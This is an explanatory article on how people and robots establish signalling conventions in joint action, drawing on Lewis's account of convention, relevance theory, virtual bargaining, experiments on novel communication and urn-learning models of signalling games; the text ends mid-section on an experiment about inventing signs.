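# Signalling conventions between people and machines in joint action

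## What is a signalling convention, and why does joint action need one?

A signalling convention is a shared rule that links a signal to a meaning. For example, a light flashing on the left side of a car means that the driver is about to turn left. The link could have been different, and it holds because senders and receivers expect each other to respect it. Such conventions matter a great deal in joint action. In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) defined the term as two or more individuals coordinating what they do in space and time to bring about a change in their environment. Examples include washing the dishes together and playing a duet. Roboticists now also use the term for people and robots acting together.

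### Carrying a table

Suppose Ana and Ben are carrying a table into the next room. Each has to know roughly where the other means to go, when the other will lift or turn, and whether the other has noticed the dog in the doorway. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, argue that partners have to predict these things, because people who only reacted to each other would be too slow to lift a loaded tray together. Talking beforehand helps only up to a point. A football team can agree before the match on how it will score, but the striker still has to reach the ball within a few hundred milliseconds.

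People acting together also need to know what their partner can see, even when they know the plan. Sebanz and colleagues describe an experiment by Clark and Krych in which one person gave instructions while a partner built a Lego model. The pairs took longer and made more errors when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace.

Two people carrying furniture get much of the information they need through the furniture itself. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) use a sofa as their running example in *Joint Action* and point out that each carrier feels the other's push and learns direction and speed from it. Engineers have begun to give robots the same sense. *WT-UMI* (2026) describes a system for whole-body handling of objects in which a humanoid robot supports a plywood table on both palms and works out from changing pressure whether the person is pushing or pulling. The robot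 in *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) infers a direction from a push and then keeps moving that way without further pushing.

Guiding the robot by force takes physical effort, and a gentler push is harder for the robot to read, as *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport* (2026) observes. The method it proposes substantially cut the force that people needed during sustained carrying. All three systems concern what the robot learns from the person, but the person also needs information from the robot. For example, the robot's cameras may have picked up the dog without any movement that Ben, at the other end of the table, could notice.

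### Two good answers and no way to choose

A simpler encounter shows why shared information about goals may still not be enough. Ana and Ben now walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to their own right or left. They pass equally well if both keep right or both keep left, but any other combination leaves them face to face. Each cell in the table gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's.

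| | Ben keeps right | Ben keeps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem, a situation with several good joint outcomes in which each party wants to do whatever fits what the other does. Both good cells are Nash equilibria, meaning neither walker could do better by changing course alone.

Suppose Ana thinks that Ben will keep right with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is *p* if she keeps right and 1 − *p* if she keeps left, so she should keep right whenever *p* is above one half. But Ben's choice depends on what he expects Ana to do, and he is making the same calculation. Thinking longer about each other's expectations doesn't help, even for a cleverer walker or a robot with more computing power, because the payoffs in the table are the same whether both keep right or both keep left. If each tosses a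 coin instead, they block each other half the time.

Sometimes the parties also disagree mildly about which solution is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped phone call. Each person would rather the other paid to call back, but either would pay rather than not talk. A robot and a person at a doorway too narrow for both are in a similar position. Each may prefer to go first, but both lose if neither gives way.

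Something outside the table has to break the tie. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for both if they matched. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, recalls Schelling's answer that players look for something each can see the other will also pick out. Past encounters can be very effective at making one choice stand out to both players, and conventions rely on them to do so.

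### Lewis's conditions

The philosopher David Lewis treated a convention as a solution to a coordination problem that keeps coming back. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account, with the work that followed it, still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis considers a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. Here the regularity is keeping right, the population is the people who use a building, and the situation is a head-on meeting in a corridor. The regularity is a convention if these five conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge among those people that they hold:

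1. Everyone conforms. Everyone who meets someone head-on keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Ana expects Ben to keep right, and he expects it of her.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. They all want to get past, and nobody minds on which side.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. If the others keep right, nobody wants a lone walker on the left.
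5. Everyone would have the same preference about some rival regularity, one that nobody could follow at the same time. Keeping left would have served.

Conditions 3 to 5 follow from the payoffs, but conditions 1 and 2 and the common knowledge depend on what people in that building have done before and what they have learned to expect. This is why two strangers with perfect logic but no shared past cannot reason their way to a convention.

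People in real corridors meet these conditions only roughly. Some drift left, and Lewis's own final version of the definition tolerates exceptions. Other philosophers have attacked almost every clause. Tyler Burge, for instance, imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their words are still conventional, so the members of a group need not know that an alternative exists. The definition still has the great merit of not requiring an explicit agreement. David Hume had already made this point with two men in a rowing boat, who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. A programmer can easily make a robot keep right and so satisfy condition 1, but it is harder to establish whether the robot expects or prefers anything.

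A signalling convention is a regularity in both how people send a signal and how others respond to it. Drivers flash the left light before turning left, and everyone else treats a left flash as announcing a left turn. The opposite code would work equally well if everyone switched. Lewis modelled this as a game between a sender who knows the situation and a receiver who has to act. Joint action needs a signalling convention because a standing rule such as "keep right" can only settle what is the same every time. Ana and Ben take the table to a different place on each occasion and lift it at a moment that no rule could fix in advance, but they can share a way of telling each other where to take it and when to lift.

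### Cues, signals and open intentions

A cue is any feature of an agent's behaviour from which another can learn something, whether or not the agent produced it for that purpose. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of an injured deer whose limp tells a wolf that it will be easy prey. The deer gains nothing by letting the wolf see it limp. A signal is behaviour that an agent produces because of its effect on a receiver, as when someone sees a friend hunting for his keys and points to the toaster where he left them.

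Biologists define signals through evolution so that they can speak of signalling without assuming that animals plan. Smaldino notes that learning and social transmission can shape signals just as genetic selection does. By the same reasoning, a designer can too, so a light on a robot is a signal if the designer fitted it to affect passers-by. The hum of the robot's motors is a cue, though people may learn more from it than from the light.

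People make some signals openly, so that their audience can recognise them as signals. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, call this ostension and explain it through two intentions. The informative intention is to inform an audience of something, and the communicative intention is for the audience to recognise that informative intention. A guest who quietly leaves an empty glass where the host will see it has only the informative intention. She hopes the host will notice and conclude that she might like a drink, but she gives no evidence that she wants him to. If she catches his attention and waves the glass, she has both intentions, and the host can normally conclude that she would like a drink, not just that she might.

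A glance, too, can inform someone whether or not it is meant to. While carrying the table with Ben, Ana looks at the left-hand door to judge its width. Her glance is a cue, because Ben learns from it where she is heading even though she had no thought of telling him. On another occasion, she meets his eyes, looks at the door, then looks back at him. This time she wants him to know the goal and to see that she is telling him. Her eye contact is an ostensive cue, which marks what comes with it as intended for him. It therefore gives Ben a reason to work out a meaning even if the two never agreed on one. A robot can copy this behaviour by turning its head to the person and then to the door, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to Ana's two intentions.

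### Smoothing the way

Partners can also make coordination easier without communicating anything in particular. In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) introduced the term coordination smoother for a change to one's own behaviour that reliably simplifies coordination. One such change is to become more predictable. People who had to synchronise their responses sped up, which made their timing less variable, and pairs with less variable timing coordinated better. Another is to adjust one's own part so that there is less to coordinate. For example, someone picking apples with a friend may pause between pulls so that they don't both shake the branches at once.

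Some smoothers are signals. For example, two pianists playing a duet raised their fingers higher, and moved their heads more in time with each other, when experimenters reduced how much of the playing they could hear. Nobody had taught them a code. Vesper and colleagues predict that, in general, a smoother helps more when one partner knows less about what the other is doing. They also count as smoothers objects whose shape divides up the work, such as a picnic basket with two handles, though in 2010 they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

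In the simplest case on their account, a person needs to keep in mind only her own task, the goal, and that her own effort won't be enough to reach it. They write this as "ME + X", where X can be another agent or just some other force. A machine can clearly be the X. People may pay it less attention than they would a person, though the evidence for this is thin and old. Sebanz and Knoblich mention an experiment, then unpublished, in which people who normally kept a partner's task in mind stopped doing so when a machine controlled the partner's actions.

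### Common ground

Lewis's conditions include common knowledge. Ordinary cooperation depends on a looser version called common ground, which is what partners know or assume together and know that they share. Clark gives the example of two people who are to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to meet there, assume that the other does too, and assume that they share this understanding.

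The requirement has endless steps, since I must know, you must know that I know, and so on. Stopping after four steps still gives 30 propositions for two people, more than anyone checks before going to a museum. Lewis proposed that a single event can serve as a basis for this knowledge if it shows each person both the fact and that the other has witnessed the same event. A spoken agreement does this, as does Ana meeting Ben's eyes before looking at the door.

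Clark separates communal common ground, which people share as members of a group such as English speakers or dentists, from personal common ground, which they build up through experiences together. He thinks artificial agents are short of both. A chatbot has no home town or profession that would tell a user what to take for granted, and no biography on which to build personal common ground. The claim about personal common ground seems weaker, because a machine that keeps a record of its past work with the same partner has at least some of the shared history that Clark finds missing, though the partner would also have to know that the machine keeps this record.

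### Fixed beforehand or found together

A signal can get its meaning in two ways, which correspond to the two kinds of common ground. In a pre-established convention, the meaning is fixed before the partners meet, by design, teaching, agreement or law, so the signal relies on what a whole community knows. In an emergent convention, the meaning develops between the partners as they interact.

A turn signal on a robot can fail as a pre-established convention, even though drivers already know turn signals. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in a corridor 1.85 metres wide. A robot came towards each participant, showed an LED turn signal and always moved to its own left, against people's habit of passing on the right. It started to turn only 2.75 metres away, too late for the person to respond to the movement itself, so only the light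 could help. Participants could not understand the light, and it did not help them. The designers had given it a meaning that participants did not share, so by Lewis's conditions it was not a convention.

A more recent simulation suggests that such a light could help if people knew what it meant. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 crossings of a busy junction. The robot got through in time on 63 per cent of the crossings when it used a light to ask people to make way, and on 84 per cent when it did not. But it signalled only when the gap ahead was narrow, and sometimes suitcases, not people, were narrowing it. Once the researchers corrected for the suitcases, they found that the light helped. However, the simulated pedestrians stepped aside every time the robot asked, so the experiment assumed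 that people understood the light, which they had not in 2018.

Passing in a corridor is a partial example of the emergent kind. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, meeting a robot head-on each time. In some conditions the robot moved to make its destination clear, and in others to show which side it would pass on. People walked more smoothly when it showed the side, and found it more competent and less tiring to deal with, particularly when it updated the side during the encounter. No rule fixed the side beforehand in that version, so the robot and person could settle it as they approached each other.

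They settled which side to pass on, but any pedestrian can already read a swerve. People also have habits about which side to take, which Goyal and colleagues discuss as a possible influence on their results. So even this signal was partly pre-established. Similarly, the meaning of a turn signal on a new kind of robot is partly open to negotiation until people have learned to trust it. Pre-established and negotiated signals therefore differ in degree, according to how much of the meaning the partners still have to work out.

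## How can a signal be understood the first time it is used?

Sometimes partners have to work out the whole meaning of a signal on the spot. When two Fuegian islanders met the explorer James Cook, they stepped forward, displayed large sticks and threw them aside. Cook took this as a sign of peace, and the two sides soon exchanged gifts and ate together on his ship. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) cites the meeting as an example of people communicating with very few shared conventions. Lewis's conditions can't explain how the signal was understood, because neither side had learned what to expect of the other.

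### Evidence of an intention

In the classical code model of communication, a communicator encodes a message into a signal and the audience decodes it with an identical copy of the code. A driver's turn signal works like this, but Cook had no code for sticks. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed an inferential model instead, in which the communicator gives evidence that she intends to convey a certain meaning and the audience infers the meaning from that evidence. Wilson and Sperber present their relevance theory as an attempt to work out this idea in detail, for gestures as well as words.

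In relevance theory, understanding starts when the audience notices that someone is openly trying to tell them something. A person who asks for attention implies that she has something worth attending to, so the audience expects this and looks for a meaning that fits. An act is more relevant, in the technical sense, the more conclusions they can draw from it and the less effort it takes to draw them. So they begin with the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, check it against what they know of the situation, and stop at the first one that is relevant enough.

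Scott-Phillips gives the example of tilting a coffee cup to ask someone for more. The tilt could also mean that the cup is chipped or that the coffee was bad. But a request for coffee comes to mind at once and gives the other person something to do, so he doesn't need to consider other meanings. He would have had no reason to look for a meaning at all if he hadn't realised that the tilt was meant for him.

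Experiments on word learning in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025) support this order of events. Listeners drew very similar inferences from a speaker's gaze or pointing and from her words, and they considered what she knew. But they no longer drew the inference when the movements before she spoke were not part of an intentional communicative act.

### A wave and a name badge

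*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) gives a richer example. Suppose Ana is chatting in a crowded conference atrium when she sees her colleague Ben arrive. She waves, points to her name badge and gestures through the crowd. Ben smiles, points the same way and sets off to find the registration desk.

No rule links a badge to a desk, so Ben has to rely on what he and Ana both know. Her wave shows that she means the gesture for him. Her badge shows that she has registered, so she must know where the desk is. She can see that he has just arrived and that the crowd is blocking his view. A helpful colleague in her position would be showing him the way.

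If the room were empty, the desk would be in plain sight and each of them would know that the other could see it, so Ana couldn't be telling Ben where it is. Chater thinks Ben would then take the same gesture as a rather officious instruction to go and register. His interpretation would change because their common ground had changed.

Ben can also improvise a signal to correct Ana. Suppose he has already registered but hasn't put his badge on. He smiles and holds his conference pack above the crowd. The obvious reason to display the pack is that it is his, though he could have borrowed it. If he only smiled and stayed where he was, Ana would probably think he had misunderstood and try again.

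This kind of reasoning can go wrong. If Ana has just changed universities, Ben may think she is pointing to the new affiliation on her badge. Or she may be gesturing to someone behind him. In that case Ben will still find the desk, but both will be embarrassed when they realise. Chater takes the embarrassment as a sign that useful information reaching someone is not enough for communication, because both parties also have to agree that one was addressing the other.

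### What would we have agreed?

Ana and Ben face a coordination problem over what a gesture means. She wants to choose a gesture that he will read correctly, and he wants to read it as she intends. As in the corridor, it doesn't help for each to predict what the other will do and choose the best response, because any code works if both use it.

In *Virtual bargaining*, Misyak and Chater (2014) propose that people ask what "we" would agree to do if we could discuss it. If the answer is obvious to both people, each can do their part without discussion. Misyak and Chater call this virtual bargaining.

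In a game called Hi-Lo, two players, Ana and Ben, separately choose "Hi" or "Lo". They win a large prize if both choose Hi, a small one if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. If Ana expects Ben to choose Lo, her best response is Lo, and the same is true for Ben, so best-response reasoning alone cannot rule out both choosing Lo. Yet in experiments people overwhelmingly choose Hi, which they would certainly have agreed to do if they could have talked first.

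When the players' interests differ, Misyak and Chater provisionally score each possible bargain by multiplying the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose one bargain gives the players 10 and 1, another gives them 5 each, and failing to agree gives them nothing. The second bargain scores higher, 25 against 10, even though its total is smaller, 10 against 11. Real bargainers would presumably choose the second too, since the player offered 1 in the first would refuse.

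Misyak and Chater tested the theory on a game in which it conflicts with best-response reasoning. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 30 if both cooperated and 20 if both defected, but someone who defected against a cooperator got 40. They added a third option, cooperating with a boobytrap, which lowered its user's payoff by 1 and made a defector lose 100. A player who only makes best responses never uses the trap, because plain cooperation always earns 1 more. Without traps, both players defect. But if they could talk, they would agree to use traps often enough to make defection unprofitable. Against someone who cooperates plainly with probability *p* and otherwise uses the trap, a defector can expect 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*). When *p* is below 13/14, this is less than the 30 he would get by cooperating, so one trap in every 14 games is just about enough.

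Eighteen students played. They defected 92.5 per cent of the time without the boobytrap but only 8.9 per cent in the full game, where they bought the trap 21.7 per cent of the time. The drop in defection is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who expects traps does best to cooperate anyway. Best-response reasoning can't explain buying the trap, but some players may have bought it by mistake or because they liked to see a defector lose. Misyak and Chater suggested ways to separate these explanations but had not yet tried them.

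In communication, the parties imagine bargaining over a code that matches the available signals to the possible messages. They need to cooperate only in imagination. Chater points out that sworn enemies could both work out what a mark would mean between friends, while each still expects the other to use it to deceive.

### One mark with opposite meanings

Misyak, Noguchi and Chater tested whether people can change such a code from one moment to the next. In their computer game, each of three boxes held either a banana, which both players wanted, or a scorpion, which both wanted to avoid. The sender could see inside the boxes, but only the receiver could open them, using one axe per box. The sender could communicate only by placing one or two white tokens on the boxes. Shadows on the ground showed how many bananas there were, though in some rounds a wall hid the shadows from the receiver.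 Twenty-two students played 64 rounds, with a new random, anonymous partner each round.

When there was one banana and one token, senders almost always put the token on the banana. When there were two bananas and two tokens, they marked both bananas 98 per cent of the time. With two bananas and only one token, marking a banana would identify only one of them, but marking the scorpion would win both if the receiver took the token to mean "avoid this box" and opened the other two. Senders marked the scorpion in 91 per cent of these rounds. It was already their most common choice the first time the situation came up, and receivers most often read it correctly, even though the token had previously meant "open this one".

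The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion when they had one token and there were two bananas. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 16 senders and 16 receivers played on different days and never learned the results of their choices.

| What the receiver had | With live partners | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two axes and a view of the shadows | 91% | 56% |
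| Two axes, but a wall in front of the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| One axe and a view of the shadows | 32% | 38% |

With only one axe, the receiver could win only one banana, so senders had no reason to reverse the code, and most didn't. With the wall in place, the receiver couldn't know that there were two bananas, so he had less reason to take the token as a warning, and senders marked the scorpion much less often in these rounds too.

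The second experiment rules out the possibility that players simply learned the reversal from its results, but it also shows that reasoning alone can be unreliable. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes in only 45 per cent of the critical rounds. If senders and receivers chose independently, both used the scorpion code in only about a quarter of those rounds. Seeing the results probably helps, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

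Misyak and colleagues argue that players reasoned jointly from what both could know, since senders acting on their own knowledge would have ignored the wall. Yet live senders marked the scorpion in nearly half of the wall rounds, when only the senders knew there were two bananas. People seem to only partly account for what their partner doesn't know.

### Recognising that an act is a signal

Players in the banana game knew that the tokens were for communicating, but people carrying a table use the same arms and legs to do the work and to signal, so they have to work out which movements are signals. *Interactionally Embedded Gestalt Principles of Multimodal Human Communication* lists three things that can help: past learning, departures from what people have learned to expect, and ostensive cues such as eye contact.

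*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) describes a game played without eye contact or familiar gestures. Each of two players moved a stick figure around a box of four coloured squares. Both players could see both figures, but each could see only the colours in their own box, which changed at random every round. They won a point if they finished on the same colour, and their score was their longest unbroken run of points. They had to communicate to agree on a colour, but could do so only through the movements that also took them to their squares.

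Five of the 12 pairs never managed to communicate and scored no more than 7. The other seven scored between 14 and 83. Five of the successful pairs took much the same route, at least most of the way. They began by always going to one colour, usually red, if they had it. Eventually a player without red did something strange, such as running back and forth along one side of the box. Her partner couldn't tell which colour she wanted, but he could see that she was departing from their usual plan, so red must be unavailable. He had understood part of a new signal, and the pair could settle the rest over later rounds.

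In a second version of the game, a colour that had just won a point was never available to both players in the next round, so always going to red no longer worked. Only two of 12 pairs learned to communicate, although any of the codes from the first version would have worked just as well. Across both versions, 17 pairs included someone who tried to show that a movement was a signal. The partner recognised the signal in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that did not. The numbers are small, and Scott-Phillips and colleagues counted a signal as noticed only if the pair went on to build a working code from it, so a player who recognised the signal but never worked out its meaning would have counted as missing it.

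### Movements with no practical point

Running back and forth stood out because it didn't get the figure anywhere. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, argue that observers normally try to explain a movement by a goal in the physical world, such as reaching for something. They see it as communicative when no such goal would be likely to produce it, and especially when this quickly becomes clear. Royka and colleagues express the observer's belief that a movement has a practical goal as

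*P*(*W* | *a*) ∝ Σ *P*(*a* | *g*) *P*(*g* | *W*) *P*(*W*),

where *a* is the movement, *W* is the hypothesis that the person is acting on the physical world, and the sum runs over every possible goal *g*. For each goal, the observer considers how likely someone with that goal would be to move in this way, and how likely anyone is to have that goal. If the total is low, the movement was probably a message.

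In one study, participants watched a moving dot that represented a person walking, and rated whether the person was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative they thought it was (correlation 0.80). But when borders in the scene gave the walker a practical reason for the detours, the average rating for the same paths fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. Other participants were asked to explain the original paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, and they did not find the odd paths significantly harder to explain than the direct ones. So observers seem to take a movement as a signal when communication is the better explanation, even if they can think of others.

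Royka and colleagues also filmed a woman making hand movements, such as wiping her hands, and asked participants whether anyone else was in the room. The question is a useful check because it doesn't mention communication. When she repeated a movement three times in a place where it could serve no purpose, 95 per cent of answers from people in the United States were yes, as were 79 per cent of answers from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. When she made the ordinary version, most people in both groups thought she was alone. In a further study, participants were asked what the woman was doing. Of the answers that gave a practical or communicative purpose, most in each group explained the odd, repeated movements as communication and the ordinary ones as practical.

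An odd movement can also convey content if it happens in the right place. In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had pairs play a game on a grid. The sender had to move a token to her own destination and show the receiver which square was his along the way. The pair lost a point for each step. Senders most often left the direct route, entered the receiver's square and came out again. Receivers then found their square 87 and 88 per cent of the time in the two samples. When senders simply passed through the square, receivers succeeded only 42 and 29 per cent of the time.

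Buidze and colleagues explain these choices through surprise. Observers most expect a moving object to continue straight, then to turn, and least expect it to go back. The surprise of a step is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a step with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit and a step with a probability of one sixteenth has a surprise of 4 bits. A computer model that chose surprising steps to mark the receiver's square, while keeping the route short, produced much the same mix of messages as people did. Receivers' pupils also widened more at the steps the model rated as more surprising, which shows that receivers noticed those steps but not that they understood them. Each pair played 120 rounds, so the success rates include many rounds played after practice.

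A robot could use the same method, but only with partners who know how it normally moves. Someone who has never seen the robot may not be able to tell a deliberate detour from its usual movement, just as players without a default colour often missed their partner's signals. A robot that repeats a movement for a technical reason may also seem to be calling for attention.

### Does it take unlimited common knowledge?

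Virtual bargaining seems to require a lot of common ground. If Ana imagines the negotiation using a fact that Ben doesn't know, they may arrive at different codes. And if the fact has to be common knowledge in the strict sense, they again face the endless steps of "I know that you know".

In *Relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1995) replace mutual knowledge with a weaker requirement. A fact is manifest to someone who can perceive or infer it, even if they haven't yet. The crowd in the atrium is manifest to both Ana and Ben, and so is the fact that it is manifest to both. Neither has to go through the endless steps of mutual knowledge. This weaker requirement also means that communication can fail, because Ben may not notice everything he could.

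Chater suggests that people assume by default that whatever they know is common knowledge, and set aside only what is clearly private, such as the names of their relatives. This shortcut takes little effort and usually works, because most of the knowledge that matters is shared. The wall rounds of the banana game fit this account, since senders sometimes failed to set aside what only they could see. But the shortcut is riskier with a machine. Ben may wrongly assume that a robot can see the crowd or knows what conference badges are for, and his experience of other people will give him no reason to doubt it.

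### Is there enough time?

Ben's reasoning about the badge takes a paragraph to write down, but he has to do it in a moment. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson argue that people interpret signals with a dedicated mental mechanism for comprehension, which has its own principles, rather than by general reasoning about minds. Evidence from infants gives this some support, because they can recognise communication without working through an adult chain of argument. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* (2018), 13-month-olds watched two agents take turns producing varied, unfamiliar signals, and recognised that the agents were passing information to each other.

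Simpler methods might also make many new signals understandable. Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, had 40 people play the grid game with computer programs as senders. One program used surprise. The most sophisticated of the others chose its route by simulating a receiver who reasoned about which routes the sender could have taken. People found their square 67 per cent of the time with the surprise program, taking 2.3 seconds, and 78 per cent of the time with the sophisticated one, taking 1.8 seconds.

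Buidze, Yao and Gläscher conclude that the two programs were comparably effective, which seems generous, since the sophisticated program did better on both measures. The statistical test is reported only as *p* > 0.001, so the difference could still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Their Bayesian analysis also gave slight evidence against equality. Still, people understood the machine's movements about two times in three when it relied on surprise alone and didn't model their thoughts.

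Two seconds is fast enough to interpret a gesture across a room, but too slow when two people are steadying a sofa on the stairs. Chater accepts that people can't work out every signal afresh. They also reuse earlier solutions, as when charades players adapt a gesture that worked for King Kong to mean another film monster. Fast joint action probably depends heavily on such precedents, with people reasoning afresh only during pauses or when something has gone wrong.

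### What a machine would have to compute

Chater concedes that a programmer who wants to build virtual bargaining into a robot faces several unsolved problems, including the lack of a complete theory of bargaining. Even a sale of one object between two people can be hard to settle if neither knows how much the other values it. Communication is easier, because neither party gains from being misunderstood, but many joint tasks also involve conflicts over who does what.

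The number of possible codes is another difficulty. There are only six ways to match three signals one-to-one with three messages, but more than 3.6 million ways to match ten with ten. Chater argues that people can ignore nearly all of these because they share a sense of which codes are natural. "Put the token on the banana" is simple to state and works for any number of boxes, while an arbitrary chart linking positions to positions is easy to mix up. A robot can narrow the options in the same way only if it is biased toward the same codes. People can rely on a common biology and upbringing to give them similar biases, but engineers have to build these into the robot or have it learn them.

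Researchers have programmed virtual bargaining for the banana game, where only the boxes, tokens and axes matter. In the conference example, almost any fact about badges, crowds or colleagues might matter. Chater therefore thinks the general problem may be as hard as modelling the whole of human intelligence, and in 2023 he judged a genuinely social robot to be very far off. He based that judgement partly on nonsensical answers from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which are poor evidence about later systems. His point about shared assumptions doesn't depend on GPT-3, because even a very capable machine has to settle on the code its human partner would choose.

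## How does a signal gain meaning through repeated use?

A machine that can't work out which code its partner would choose may still reach a shared one by trial and error. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and others explain a signal's meaning by its past success. A sender tends to repeat the signals that worked, a receiver tends to repeat the responses that worked, and eventually the two habits fit together. Neither has to think about what the other intends. They need not even know they are communicating, as Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011).

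### Two doors and two signals

Suppose Ana and Ben spend a day carrying tables out of a hall. Each table goes through either the kitchen door or the garden door, with equal probability, and only Ana knows which. She can tap the table once or twice, and Ben then steps towards one of the doors. They each gain a point if he picks the correct door. At the start of the day, the taps have no agreed meaning.

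This is a Lewis signalling game with two states (the destinations), two signals (the taps) and two acts (Ben's steps). Each player has four possible rules, and the table shows how often each pair of rules succeeds.

| | Ben: one tap kitchen, two taps garden | Ben: one tap garden, two taps kitchen | Ben: always kitchen | Ben: always garden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: one tap for kitchen, two for garden | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
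| Ana: one tap for garden, two for kitchen | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Ana: always one tap | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Ana: always two taps | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two combinations that always succeed are the game's signalling systems. The four cells in the bottom right corner are also Nash equilibria, although Ben learns nothing from the taps. If Ana always taps once, Ben gains nothing by listening, and if Ben always heads for the kitchen, Ana gains nothing by varying her taps. There are also "babbling" equilibria, in which Ana taps at random, Ben ignores the taps and picks a door at random, and they succeed half the time.

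### Learning with urns

Skyrms studied a simple way of learning this game, which *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, describes with urns. Ana has one urn for each door, and each urn starts with a "one tap" ball and a "two taps" ball. Ben has one urn for each number of taps, and each starts with a "kitchen" ball and a "garden" ball. Ana draws a ball from the urn for the current destination and taps accordingly. Ben draws from the urn for the taps he heard and steps accordingly. Both put their balls back. If they succeeded, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn. If they failed, nothing changes. The probability of drawing a given choice from an urn is therefore proportional to one, for the starting ball, plus the number of times that choice has succeeded.

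In the first round they succeed with probability one half. Suppose the table is for the kitchen, Ana taps once and Ben steps towards the kitchen. Ana's kitchen urn now holds two "one tap" balls and one "two taps" ball, and Ben's one-tap urn holds two "kitchen" balls and one "garden" ball. If the next table is also for the kitchen, they can succeed with one tap or with two, and the total probability is

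(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or 61 per cent.

If it is for the garden, Ana is still equally likely to tap once or twice, but one tap now tends to send Ben to the kitchen:

(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or 42 per cent.

Their average chance of success across the two doors has risen only from 50 to 51.4 per cent. What happens next depends on the second round.

| Second round | Probability | Chance of success afterwards |
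| --- | --- | --- |
| Success: kitchen, one tap | 16/72 | 53.1% |
| Success: garden, two taps | 9/72 | 55.6% |
| Success: kitchen, two taps | 6/72 | 50% |
| Success: garden, one tap | 6/72 | 50% |
| Failure | 35/72 | 51.4% |

The successes in the top two rows strengthen the code that began by accident in the first round. Together they are about twice as likely as the two successes that cancel it, so a small lead tends to grow.

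Argiento and colleagues proved this tendency mathematically. Suppose *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the shares of Ana's balls that link the kitchen to one and two taps, and *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the same shares for the garden. The difference *K*₁*G*₂ − *K*₂*G*₁ is zero exactly when her taps carry no information about the door. Whenever it is above or below zero, further play moves it further from zero on average, until the pair reach one of the two perfect codes. Babbling is therefore an unstable equilibrium. If the doors are equally likely and the urns start out equal, the pair's success rate tends to 100 per cent with probability 1, and each code is equally likely to win. This is a long-run result, and it sets no limit on how many tables they may carry to the wrong door first.

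### When learning sticks

The guarantee fails with more than two states. Suppose there is also a cellar, and Ana can tap up to three times. She taps once for either the kitchen or the garden, and two or three times for the cellar. Ben goes to the cellar on two or three taps and guesses between the kitchen and the garden on one tap. They succeed two thirds of the time. If Ana alone tries to fix this by reserving two taps for the garden, Ben will still go to the cellar when he hears them, and their success rate will fall to one half. This is a partial pooling equilibrium, in which one signal covers several states while several signals are used for another state.

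Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, report 1,000 simulated runs of urn learning for each size of game, with a million plays per run. They counted a run as a failure if its success rate ended below 80 per cent. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four, and 59.4 per cent with eight. Even the failed runs did better than chance. Hu and colleagues have since proved that, for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, the expected success rate rises on average and converges, but there is a positive probability that the resulting code is imperfect.

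Unequal probabilities also cause trouble, even with two states. If nine tables in ten go to the kitchen, Ben can succeed 90 per cent of the time by ignoring Ana and always heading for the kitchen. These successes reinforce whatever she happened to tap, and because failure carries no penalty, nothing undoes the habit.

Barrett and Zollman found that learners do better when they can lose old habits. When players in the eight-state game added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the share of runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 41 to 89 per cent. Letting old rewards fade also helped in the three-state game. A machine that learns this way should therefore not weight its whole history equally, because early half-successes can lock in a poor code.

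### Inventing signs from scratch

People can learn what signals mean by using them, but they rarely rely on use alone. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005), ten pairs played a video game from separate places. Each player controlled a figure in one of four connected rooms, each with a different icon on its floor, and could see only the room that figure was in. The pair had to bring their figures into the same room, and each figure could change rooms only once. Without communicating, a pair could expect to win half the rounds.

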